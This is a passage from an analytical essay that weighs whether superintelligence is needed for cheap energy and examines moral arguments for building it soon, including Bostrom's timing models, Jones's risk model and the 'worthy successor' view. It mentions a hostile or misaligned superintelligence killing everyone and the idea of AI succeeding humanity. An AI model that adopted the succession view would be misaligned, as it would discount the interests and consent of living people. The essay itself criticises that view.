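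The writer Tomas Pueyo has a more complete argument. In *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, he starts with the price of food and asks what each ingredient is made from. Food needs fertiliser, fertiliser needs ammonia and phosphate, and moving any of it needs a truck, which needs steel, which needs ore. He finds that every such chain ends in the same four scarce things: land, raw materials, energy and human work.

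He then tries to eliminate all four. Better technology makes energy cheap. Cheap energy makes raw materials plentiful, because people could extract them from poorer sources or even turn one element into another. Land stops being scarce when crops grow indoors under artificial light and people can live in places that are now too hostile. Human work, he says, "is just intelligence", so AI can supply it. His best evidence is the price of light. An hour of light took five hours' work in 1800 and takes less than a second's work today.

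The history of lighting shows that knowledge can make a scarce thing cheap, but people also had to build the power stations, wires and lamp factories. Pueyo's reduction of work to intelligence omits that construction. He hopes that energy will become like water in rich countries, which people pay for but barely notice. Rain is free, and as Pueyo says, the water bill is mostly for infrastructure, its upkeep and treatment. Electricity from a free fuel would have the same kind of bill. Several of his later steps, such as making rare elements and lighting indoor farms, only make sense if that bill is close to zero.

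### What electricity costs now

*Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual survey by the investment bank Lazard, estimates how much a new American power plant must earn per kWh over its life to cover construction, financing, fuel and upkeep. The figures below exclude subsidies.

| New plant | Construction cost per kW of capacity | Total cost per kWh | Share of total that repays construction and finance |
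|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar farm | $1,250–1,850 | 4.0–9.8 cents | 85–90% |
| Onshore wind | $1,900–2,750 | 3.7–9.9 cents | 85–86% |
| Gas, combined cycle | $1,450–2,100 | 5.1–12.9 cents | 49–71% |
| Coal | $3,495–7,405 | 7.2–17.7 cents | 71–77% |
| Nuclear | $12,300–17,570 | 17.5–25.5 cents | 84–87% |

Sun and wind are free, and uranium is nearly free. At the low end of the nuclear range, fuel accounts for 0.9 of the 17.5 cents. Yet nuclear power is now the most expensive entry in the table, although Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Lazard's nuclear figures show that cheap fuel does not guarantee cheap power. However, they come from two reactors in Georgia that ran far over budget, so they are a poor guide to what a well-run programme could achieve.

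Because so much of the money goes on construction, the cost of power depends heavily on the return that investors demand. When Lazard lowers the assumed average cost of finance from 10% to 4.2%, with no improvement in the technology, the average cost of solar power falls from 8.3 to 5.3 cents per kWh and that of nuclear power from 29.1 to 13.0 cents.

Storage adds to the cost of solar and wind power. A kWh that passes through a large four-hour battery costs 21 to 29 cents, including 6 or 7 cents for the power that charges it. Only some of a solar farm's output has to be stored, so solar power with batteries costs 6.1 to 15.6 cents per kWh. Lazard also estimates the cost of backing up a solar farm so that the grid can count on its full capacity when demand is highest. Across six regional grids, this backup adds from 2.6 cents per kWh on the Great Plains to 6.2 cents in Texas.

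These figures exclude most of the cost of the network that carries power to customers. A breakthrough in generation would not change that part of the bill.

### Cheap energy means cheap construction

A short calculation shows how cheap a plant would have to be. If the fuel is free and upkeep costs nothing, then

cost per kWh = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ h

where C is the construction cost per kW, r the yearly cost of finance, n the number of years over which the owner repays it, and h the hours that the plant runs in a year.

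If a plant costs $5,000 per kW and the owner finances it at 8% over 30 years, the repayments come to about $444 a year per kW. Running 90% of the time, the plant produces 7,884 kWh a year per kW, so the owner has to earn about 5.6 cents per kWh to cover the repayments. A gas plant can match this today where gas is cheap. At $500 per kW, the cost would fall to about 0.56 cents per kWh, which would significantly change what people could afford to do with energy.

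The cheapest plant in Lazard's survey is a simple gas turbine for use at peak times, at $1,100 per kW. A $500 plant would have to cost less than half that and need no fuel. The target is harder for solar power, because even a well-sited American farm produces only about 30% of what it would if the sun always shone. A solar farm would have to cost about $167 per kW to deliver power at 0.56 cents, less than a seventh of the lowest figure in the table. Upkeep, which is negligible today, would then add more than half as much again.

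Network costs further limit how much cheaper generation lowers electricity prices. Suppose that wires and billing add 5 cents per kWh. A tenfold fall in the cost of generation, from 5.6 to 0.56 cents, would then cut the customer's price only by about half, from 10.6 to about 5.6 cents. The unchanged network cost limits the saving, just as weak links limit growth in the weak-link models of the whole economy. A factory next to the power station could avoid most of the network charge, so cheap generation would benefit aluminium smelters and data centres more than households.

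### Solar power and batteries

Ordinary human effort, with no AI directing it, has already cut the cost of one source of energy tenfold. According to Lazard, the average cost of power from a new American solar farm fell from 35.9 cents per kWh in 2009 to 3.6 cents in 2021. Manufacturers, most of them Chinese, built bigger factories and made thousands of small improvements, and many governments paid for the early, expensive panels.

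The cost has since nearly doubled, to 6.9 cents in 2026. Lazard attributes the rise to higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supplier prices. The cost of the cheapest four-hour battery projects also rose, from 11.5 to 21 cents per kWh between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, largely because new American tariffs cut developers off from cheap Chinese cells. American engineers still knew how to build solar farms, but financing and trade conditions had changed, and greater intelligence has no direct influence on either.

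The outlook is better outside the United States. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported in May 2026 that combinations of solar, wind and storage increasingly supply power around the clock at costs that compete with fossil fuels, according to a summary by PV Tech.

The growth of solar power is therefore limited mainly by capital and permission, and to a lesser extent by labour. Human-level AI could help with much of this by surveying sites, writing permit applications, running the studies that grid operators require before they connect a plant and, given robots, installing the panels. Some new ideas would help too, especially for storage. A four-hour battery can store solar power from the afternoon for the evening but not from summer for winter, so a country with dark winters needs either cheap long-term storage or a second source of power. Chemists have several candidates for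 long-term storage, and more and better researchers would help develop them, but the problem is probably within human ability.

Some of the remaining delays are in equipment. The International Energy Agency's presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the current bottlenecks, with waits of years. More factories would shorten the wait for transformers, but a transmission line also needs the consent of everyone whose land it crosses.

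### Fusion

Superhuman intelligence seems more relevant to fusion than to other routes to cheap energy. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, and its fuel is plentiful. The usual machine is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, or electrically charged gas, that is hotter than the Sun's core.

Physicists measure progress in fusion by Q, the energy that fusion produces divided by the energy that heats the fuel. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes that only one machine has passed a Q of 1, the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets. Shankland works for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which, as of August, planned to start its SPARC tokamak within months. The company designed SPARC for a Q above 10 and says it has tested 13 of the main magnets without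 finding the inconsistencies its engineers had feared. A power station needs a Q well above 1, because Q leaves out the losses in making electricity and the power the rest of the plant consumes.

Other companies are less sure of their dates. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion, a start-up in which Altman has invested, is now hedging on when it expects to sell electricity.

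AI has helped most clearly with controlling the plasma. Disturbances can grow within milliseconds, while an alert human operator takes seconds to respond and the best simulations take days or months to run. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* describes PACMAN, a system that combines several machine-learning models in one control loop. It reads the sensors, predicts what the plasma will do and adjusts the machine about every 20 milliseconds. Its developers have tested it in five experiments on a working device.

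A second approach trains the controller by trial and error in a simulated tokamak. Google DeepMind was the first to use this approach, on a medium-sized machine in Switzerland. The company Next Step Fusion has since used it on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego nearly twice as large, according to NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion*. Its controller took raw readings from magnetic sensors and sent commands directly to one set of coils.

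No person could do what these controllers do, but they are specialised AI, like AlphaFold. This counts against the argument that people need superintelligence to get fusion, because one of the steps most clearly beyond human ability needed only a fast, narrow program.

Materials are a harder case. The start-up Hephaestus announced in October 2026 that its AI had found new superconductors for fusion magnets that contain no rare-earth elements. Hephaestus Technologies' *Hephaestus Exits Stealth Having Raised $17.2M to Supply Rare-Earth-Free HTS Superconductors* gives 2027 as the start of manufacturing, and so far the company has made the materials only at laboratory scale. A press release from a company seeking customers is weak evidence, but searching a very large number of possible compounds suits AI. Developing the reactor's inner wall suits it less, because in most designs fast neutrons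 bombard the wall for years, and no existing machine can fully reproduce those conditions. A superintelligence might propose a much better alloy than any metallurgist could, but someone would still have to irradiate a sample and wait for the results.

Even if AI solved all of this, the cost of construction would remain. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* reports on an ETH Zurich study of fusion's experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total number of plants doubles. Earlier projections had assumed 8 to 20%, but the ETH researchers estimated 2 to 8%, based on other technologies of similar size and complexity. At those lower rates, building more plants would never cut the cost tenfold. Starting from one plant, a tenfold fall takes about ten doublings at 20%, or some 1,300 plants, and almost 28 doublings at 8%, or about 200 million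 plants.

Bohnlein, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, also expect commercial fusion plants to be decades away. Both judgements are based on technologies that people designed at the usual human pace, so a supporter of superintelligence can fairly object that they assume a superintelligence wouldn't do better. It might design a reactor simple enough to mass-produce like cars. But if the reactor drives a steam turbine, the plant still needs the turbine, cooling and buildings that a coal station has. A new American coal station costs at least $3,495 per kW, and only part of that is for the boiler, which fusion would replace. To get near $500, the superintelligence would also have to improve a lot of equipment unrelated to fusion.

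Fusion needs new ideas, but it needs experiments and capital at least as much. It is also unclear how much the ideas would be worth, since fission has had nearly free fuel for 70 years and still hasn't made energy cheap.

### Robots that build power stations

If construction makes energy expensive, cheaper builders should make energy cheap. Altman's robots are based on this idea, and so is what Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar called an "industrial explosion" in their 2025 paper of that name, a process in which machines build machines that build more machines.

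Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast this could go, deliberately assuming no superintelligence and no new technology. His AGI can do human work as competently as a skilled employee and at a competitive price, which is a higher bar than matching a typical person's abilities. He argues that any such system could also run robots, because people have operated machines skilfully by remote control since the 1940s and the missing piece was a cheap mind to control them.

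Binder's method comes from Wassily Leontief, an economist who recorded what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaces workers with robots and chips. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years if he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is of little use without workers to staff it. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30 of labour an hour and never stops would pay for itself in six weeks.

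Electricity generation would grow more slowly than robots at first, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. Binder expects generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. If countries chose not to burn more fossil fuel and relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, the whole economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

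This is the most direct evidence against the claim that abundant energy needs superintelligence, but it is a calculation, not an observation. The early stages look slower when one counts actual parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The first shortage would be in reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer now in production went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000 robots a year. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries.

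Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that funding is unlimited. They judge that by the end of 2030, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Ten million robots working day and night would work as many hours as about 40 million full-time workers, whereas billions of people do physical work. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, so their figures and Binder's mostly concern different periods. Together, the two sets of figures suggest several slow years before any explosion.

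Fast growth would also affect the price of energy, which people who promise abundance tend to overlook. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid one another for machinery and builders. Finance should become more expensive as well. An investor who can double a stock of machines in two years earns about 41% a year, and has no reason to put money into a power station that returns 8%. At a 41% return, the $5,000 plant in the earlier example would have to charge about 26 cents per kWh, measured relative to the price of other machines. Construction would have to become nearly five times cheaper relative to those machines to bring the energy price back to where it started. Energy could therefore be abundant for some years before it was cheap. Once growth slowed and returns fell, the low cost of robot labour would bring the price down.

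The self-expanding economy needs labour, which human-level AI would supply, capital, which the economy would supply itself, and permission to build. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, the researcher Carl Shulman grants that rich countries often block new homes and power plants, but he expects some governments to see the profits and invite the builders in, as Dubai has done. Binder agrees that somebody would give permission. They are probably right about the world as a whole. A permissive emirate could export cheap aluminium and computing, but its power stations would do little to lower electricity bills in Ohio.

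Shulman adds that unlimited cheap lawyers would make it easier to get through the paperwork. But these lawyers would be equally available to the neighbours who want to stop the project.

### Data centres and local opposition

For now, AI is another large user of electricity. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was 1.5% of the world's electricity use by IEA figures, and the agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3%. Electricity use grew by 17% across all data centres in 2025, and by 50% at those that specialise in AI.

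Energy demand is growing even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. As AI has improved, people have moved on to uses such as video generation and long tasks by agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. More capable systems could lead to the same shift, adding to the demand they were meant to relieve.

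This need not make power more expensive. A steady new customer can spread the fixed costs of a grid that has spare capacity, but where supply is tight, the grid needs new plants and lines. Developers who cannot get a grid connection are turning to their own gas generators, and for reliability they have to install 30 to 70% more capacity than they use. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so other buyers have to wait longer.

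The IEA also estimates that known uses of existing AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could cut energy use by 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity that data centres are projected to use in 2030, though much of the saving would be in fuel. When the agency surveyed energy companies, the greatest barrier they named was a lack of digital skills among their staff.

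The agency notes that communities are increasingly resisting data centres over electricity prices and the environment. Their objections matter to the larger promise because abundant energy would require far more construction than data centres have so far. Residents who oppose a data centre are unlikely to welcome a solar farm, a substation and a robot factory. As with Fukuyama's city water systems, a cleverer plan would settle only some of these disputes.

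### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat hardly affects the climate at present, but it would if energy use doubled enough times. Shulman considers the planet's ability to shed heat the hardest physical limit on growth to get around. He puts humanity's energy use on the scale of 10^13 watts, and the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts.

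Releasing heat equal to 1% of that sunlight would add about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Reaching that level would take 100 to 200 times today's energy use. An economy that doubled its energy use every two years would get there in only 13 to 15 years.

Shulman suggests that people could harvest 5 or 10% of the sunlight, enough for a million watts per person. Solar panels could supply this much power while heating the planet much less than fusion reactors would. A panel absorbs light that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the ground. All the heat from a fusion reactor is additional, and reactors supplying a million watts per person would heat the planet several times as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Fusion, the energy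 source people most often associate with superintelligence, would therefore be the first to be limited by the heat it adds.

On Earth, at least, waste heat rules out the literal version of Pueyo's world without limits, but it doesn't prevent cheaper energy at levels of use near today's. Shulman's answer is to move the computers into space and send their results back.

### What superintelligence would add

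The strong reading of Son and Wu's first premise implies that people could never achieve very cheap energy by themselves. That is hard to believe, because people cut the cost of solar power by 90% in 12 years, and another 90% cut would bring it well below a cent per kWh.

The argument's second premise, that additional labour is a poor substitute for greater ability, is even weaker when applied to cheap energy. Labour accounts for much of the cost of a power station, both directly and through the price of every component, so millions of tireless workers of ordinary skill might lower the price of electricity more than one brilliant physicist would.

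A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the second tenfold fall may be harder than the first, because the easy savings have gone and the remaining cost is in glass, metal, land and wiring. Robots would make these cheaper without reducing the amount that each plant needs. A superintelligence might design a solar film that needs no frame, a battery made from common salts or a reactor with a tenth of the parts, and do so in a few years where human engineers would take 50. Such designs could lower the price of energy from what is cheap by today's standards to half a cent, and nobody can show that human-level AI would achieve this as quickly.

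The reply supports a claim about speed and about the last part of the fall in cost. It depends on how much material a power plant physically needs, which greater intelligence could discover but not change. It also concerns only the cost of generation. A utility that received a perfect design tomorrow would still have to raise the money, order the transformers and find a county willing to have the plant.

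## Moral arguments for building superintelligence soon

People who want superintelligence soon usually appeal to moral benefits larger than economic gains, such as saving those who would otherwise die of disease and old age, or allowing vast numbers of people to live in the future. Others hope that it would protect humanity from other catastrophes, or think that superintelligent minds would be valuable in themselves. These arguments assume that the benefits would arrive despite slow experiments and other bottlenecks, and concern how much risk to the human species would be worth accepting for them.

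### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will die soon without it. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everybody's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now raises life expectancy when

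(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Almost all of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it gave people only 20 more years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The calculation shows only which choice gives more expected years. In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for the share of the population that dies instead of the chance that everyone dies. The simple model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance of extinction and to the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, which is a reason to doubt that expected years are all that matters in judging the first.

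### When a year's delay is worth it

People can also build superintelligence later, after more work on safety. Delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die while they wait. Bostrom's model weighs these two effects against each other.

Suppose the risk is 20% now and a year's safety work would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. If developers go ahead now, the average person can expect 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. If they wait, anyone still alive a year later can expect 0.82 × 1,400 = 1,148 years, a gain of 28. But in the model, an average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which lowers that expectation by about 28.7 years. The two effects almost cancel, and the year of ordinary life before launch makes waiting very slightly better.

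In general, it is worth waiting as long as

p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where p is the current risk, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (0.025), m₁ the rate after it (0.0007) and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In the example, the threshold is about 19%. Starting from 20%, Bostrom's best delay is therefore only eight months. Starting from 50% it is 9.4 years, and from 5% there should be no delay at all. Very slow safety work also favours going ahead early, because waiting achieves so little. (One entry in his table looks wrong. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he gives a delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

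The threshold depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths annually, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. His rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough to survive a short delay. The table shows how much the threshold falls with the present death rate.

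| Cut in risk from a year's safety work | Wait while risk is above (2.5% die each year) | Wait while risk is above (0.8% die each year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months. The death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged during that time, so the lower thresholds apply only to the first several years. Even so, a short delay would do much less harm than Bostrom's model implies.

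It also compares superintelligence with a world in which medicine hardly improves. The line between AGI and superintelligence matters to anyone deciding whether to stop at human level, but Bostrom does not define either term precisely because he thinks his argument does not depend on where one draws it. If human-level or specialised AI found treatments that gave people 400 more years of life, m₀ would fall to 0.0025. With safety work that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, it would then be worth waiting until the risk was below 1.7%.

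Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he thinks quick gains from near-human AI are unlikely, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Those obstacles would also delay treatments developed by a superintelligence, though perhaps less. So the argument from present lives supports quickly building whatever AI can end ageing, which means superintelligence only if no weaker AI would be enough.

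### Discounting and diminishing returns

The 97% figure gives a year of life in the thirtieth century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom also runs the model with a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year worth 3% less than the one before. At a steady death rate m, a lifetime is worth 1/(m + 0.03) years. The 1,400 years become about 33 and the 40 years about 18, so the break-even risk for building now or never falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life today, the break-even risk would rise to 72%.

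People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Bostrom represents this with a curve from health economics. At his middle setting, a person would need about a 60% chance of success before risking their life to double its value, whereas someone indifferent to risk would need 50%. He combines this curve with the 3% discount and the doubled quality of life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.4 years. Even in this more cautious version of the model, developers would go ahead after that delay with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone, a danger that people would tolerate in hardly any other technology.

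Bostrom's last refinement is to develop the system quickly and then pause before full deployment, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers may learn much more once they can examine the actual system, which may also help with their work. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk is 20% when the system first exists, the best pause is at most 1.3 years in all eight of his scenarios.

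Nobody has measured these rates. A large early gain in safety is an assumption, and without that gain there is less reason to hurry to build a capable system to study. Tests would also help less than hoped. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four out of five tests on average. He stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

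### Wealth and longer life in Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies how much risk would be worth taking if superintelligence brought wealth but did not lengthen life. According to Markus Academy (2023), which hosted a talk on the model, a planner chooses how many years to use AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being people get from consumption.

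If growth is g and the yearly risk is δ, this comes to maximising

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

over the years of use T, where c₀ is today's consumption and u is well-being. More years make people richer but give them more chances to die. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point the planner should stop. That point comes when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption.

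The answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, which economists measure with γ (gamma). The table below uses 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk, both taken from the summary of Jones's work in The Digital Speaker's *AI*. It also assumes that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption.

| γ | Well-being added by each doubling of consumption | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
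|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same each time | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

A small change in preferences thus determines whether people should accept a one-in-three risk of human extinction or use AI only briefly and in a limited way. At γ = 2, there is a limit to the risk that any amount of wealth can justify. On the table's assumptions, a year of present life is worth 6 units of well-being, and a year with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. People with those preferences should therefore not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death, about 14%, however much they could consume.

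Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because a second century at today's standard of living is worth as much as the first. Doubling a lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50% in a single gamble. In SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, Jones says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. The two gains people most often expect from superintelligence are the end of most disease and very cheap energy. The model therefore gives nearly all the moral weight to ending disease, and little to cheap energy unless it also saves lives.

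The model leaves out the possibility that a slower route might reach the same wealth more safely. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added growth from other sources and the safety gained by pausing to the model. He later found that an error in his code had affected his results on pauses. In the corrected version, a pause was the best choice in some cases where it had not been in the original.

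### What people alive now want

In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what existing people care about, including their children's happiness, the world's survival and, for some, living in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives works in both directions, since the young also want their parents to live. He concedes that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

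For people who discount the future at 3% a year, the break-even risk for building superintelligence now rather than never falls from 44% to 28% if they value humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own lives. It falls further if they value humanity's survival more than that.

People disagree about how much the living care about future generations. One commenter points to falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions as signs that most people put their families' present welfare well ahead of distant generations. Another replies that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy. The behaviour of parents and voters shows that they discount the future heavily, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction, which is what the model assumes.

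The same critic notes that the reasoning would have applied to every earlier generation. If an alchemist had offered people in the Middle Ages a small chance of immortality at a large risk to the species, a person-affecting calculation could have favored accepting. Defenders can answer that superintelligence is a far better bet than alchemy. But a rule under which every generation would have risked all later ones for its own survival is a poor guide for a species that hopes to last.

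In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, planners who accept a 20% risk on people's behalf are overriding those people's preferences for their own supposed good. Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, but Bostrom's figures aren't based on a survey either, at least not one about this kind of gamble.

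Bostrom replies to his critics that the person-affecting view is not his whole ethics, and that it is useful to work out its implications because it may be part of a better theory. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means that the best-known calculation in favour of haste leaves out considerations he thinks important.

### Future people

In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts everyone who might ever live and estimates how many of those lives humanity loses by settling space late. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, humanity loses more than 10^13 potential lives for every second of delay. If computers built around the stars ran human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

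Bostrom argues that anyone who wants the largest number of good lives should put safety before speed, even if advancing technology by one second would do more good than any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

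The paper's closing pages introduce an argument that his later paper develops. A person-affecting utilitarian, he writes, has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age, and so has more reason to value speed. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they differ on whose welfare counts.

The 2003 calculation assumes that creating a happy person is a benefit comparable to helping someone who already exists. Many philosophers reject this assumption, and without it future people provide little reason for speed or for safety. If the assumption holds, they provide a very strong reason for safety. Either way, the argument doesn't support rushing unless speed itself makes humanity safer. Nor does it support giving up superintelligence for ever, because losing most of humanity's potential would also count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

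### Protection from other catastrophes

An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could destroy humanity while it waits for safer AI. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce most such risks. If so, delay would lower the danger from AI but prolong the other dangers, and whether it helped on balance would depend on which effect was larger.

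The same calculation works for humanity's survival, with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, h, in place of individual deaths. Survival is most likely if people wait until the danger from AI has fallen to h/(h + r). If h is 0.1% a year, the danger from AI starts at 20%, and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, people should wait 29 years, until the danger is 0.9%. If h is 1% a year, they should wait about eight years, until it is 8.7%. Binder (2021) uses a similar model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

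The calculation assumes that human-level AI would not reduce h, which is doubtful because many protective measures need competent labour more than brilliance. Hospitals could test far more samples for new viruses, laboratories could check orders for dangerous genetic material, and programmers could repair the software that runs power grids. Human-level AI could do much of this work, provided people gave it access. Some protection needs no AI. Masayoshi Son hoped that superintelligence would deal with a meteor, but in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

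The risk of war would be harder for superintelligence to reduce. Bostrom expects it to help countries coordinate and to advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions. But leaders already have advisers who tell them that a nuclear war would be a disaster, and the main difficulty is whether rivals trust one another. A very capable AI might help by inventing better ways to verify agreements, but building one could also frighten a rival into attacking before it was finished.

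The case for building superintelligence, rather than stopping at human-level AI, is strongest for threats that do not yet exist. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls a cheap, simple way to cause global catastrophe a "recipe for ruin", and thinks science will probably discover one eventually. If the recipe were a new pathogen, a superintelligence might design a defence in time even if a million ordinary researchers could not.

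Nielsen nevertheless treats superintelligence as part of the danger, because it would speed up all discovery, including that of such recipes. By superintelligence he means a system that far exceeds an intelligent human, which is a lower bar than outperforming large groups of experts. Alignment would not remove the problem, since a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult. The only defence against some recipes might be to prevent anyone from developing them, which depends more on who controls research than on how clever the defenders are.

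Of all threats, human-level AI is probably least able to counter a hostile superintelligence. This gives a country a reason to build a superintelligence before its rivals do, but the reason disappears if nobody builds one.

Stopping at human level might also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that AI just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or direct swarms of drones. If so, the years around human level could be the most dangerous, which would be a reason to pass through them quickly. When he doubles the background death rate in his model, the best pauses shorten only modestly, though a larger rise would shorten them more. The argument also requires that superintelligence help defenders more than attackers. If it helped both equally, passing quickly through one dangerous period would only lead to a worse one.

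### Superintelligent minds as an end in themselves

Some people would welcome superintelligence even if humanity gained nothing from it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. He thinks people should prepare for the succession and could regard the machines as a kind of offspring. The writer Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it determine the future.

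Sutton's claim is partly a forecast. Even if more intelligent beings do tend to gain power, that would not make their rule good, just as an invading army's success does not show that it deserved to win. Faggella avoids this problem by requiring the successor to be morally valuable. But he then has to explain what makes a mind valuable, and great ability is not enough. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) explains that, on a standard view in the field, almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips.

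A successor's life would presumably also have to be worth something to the successor. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has experiences, so people who handed the future to machines might replace every being capable of joy with systems that feel nothing, or create enormous numbers of minds that suffer. Either mistake could be permanent, whereas waiting until consciousness is better understood would use up a small part of a future that may last billions of years. So a person who values machine minds as highly as human ones has the same reason for caution that Bostrom gave in 2003.

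It is also unclear why the minds would have to be superintelligent. If a machine can have a good life, one of human ability might too, and people do not ordinarily think that a genius's happiness counts for more than anyone else's. A defender could say that greater minds would be capable of richer experiences. That may be true, but tests of problem-solving provide no evidence for it.

A related argument is that preventing future AIs from existing would wrong them. David Wood, who heard it at a 2024 summit on AI, considers it a sleight of hand. Those who never exist cannot resent it, and on a person-affecting view they have no claim to be created. The argument is also hard to combine with the one from present lives, which is based only on the interests of people who already exist.

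The most direct objection is that existing people have projects, children and places they love, and most of them have not agreed to be replaced. A parent may be glad to have a child outlive them, but normally gets to live a full life first.

### Who may accept the risk

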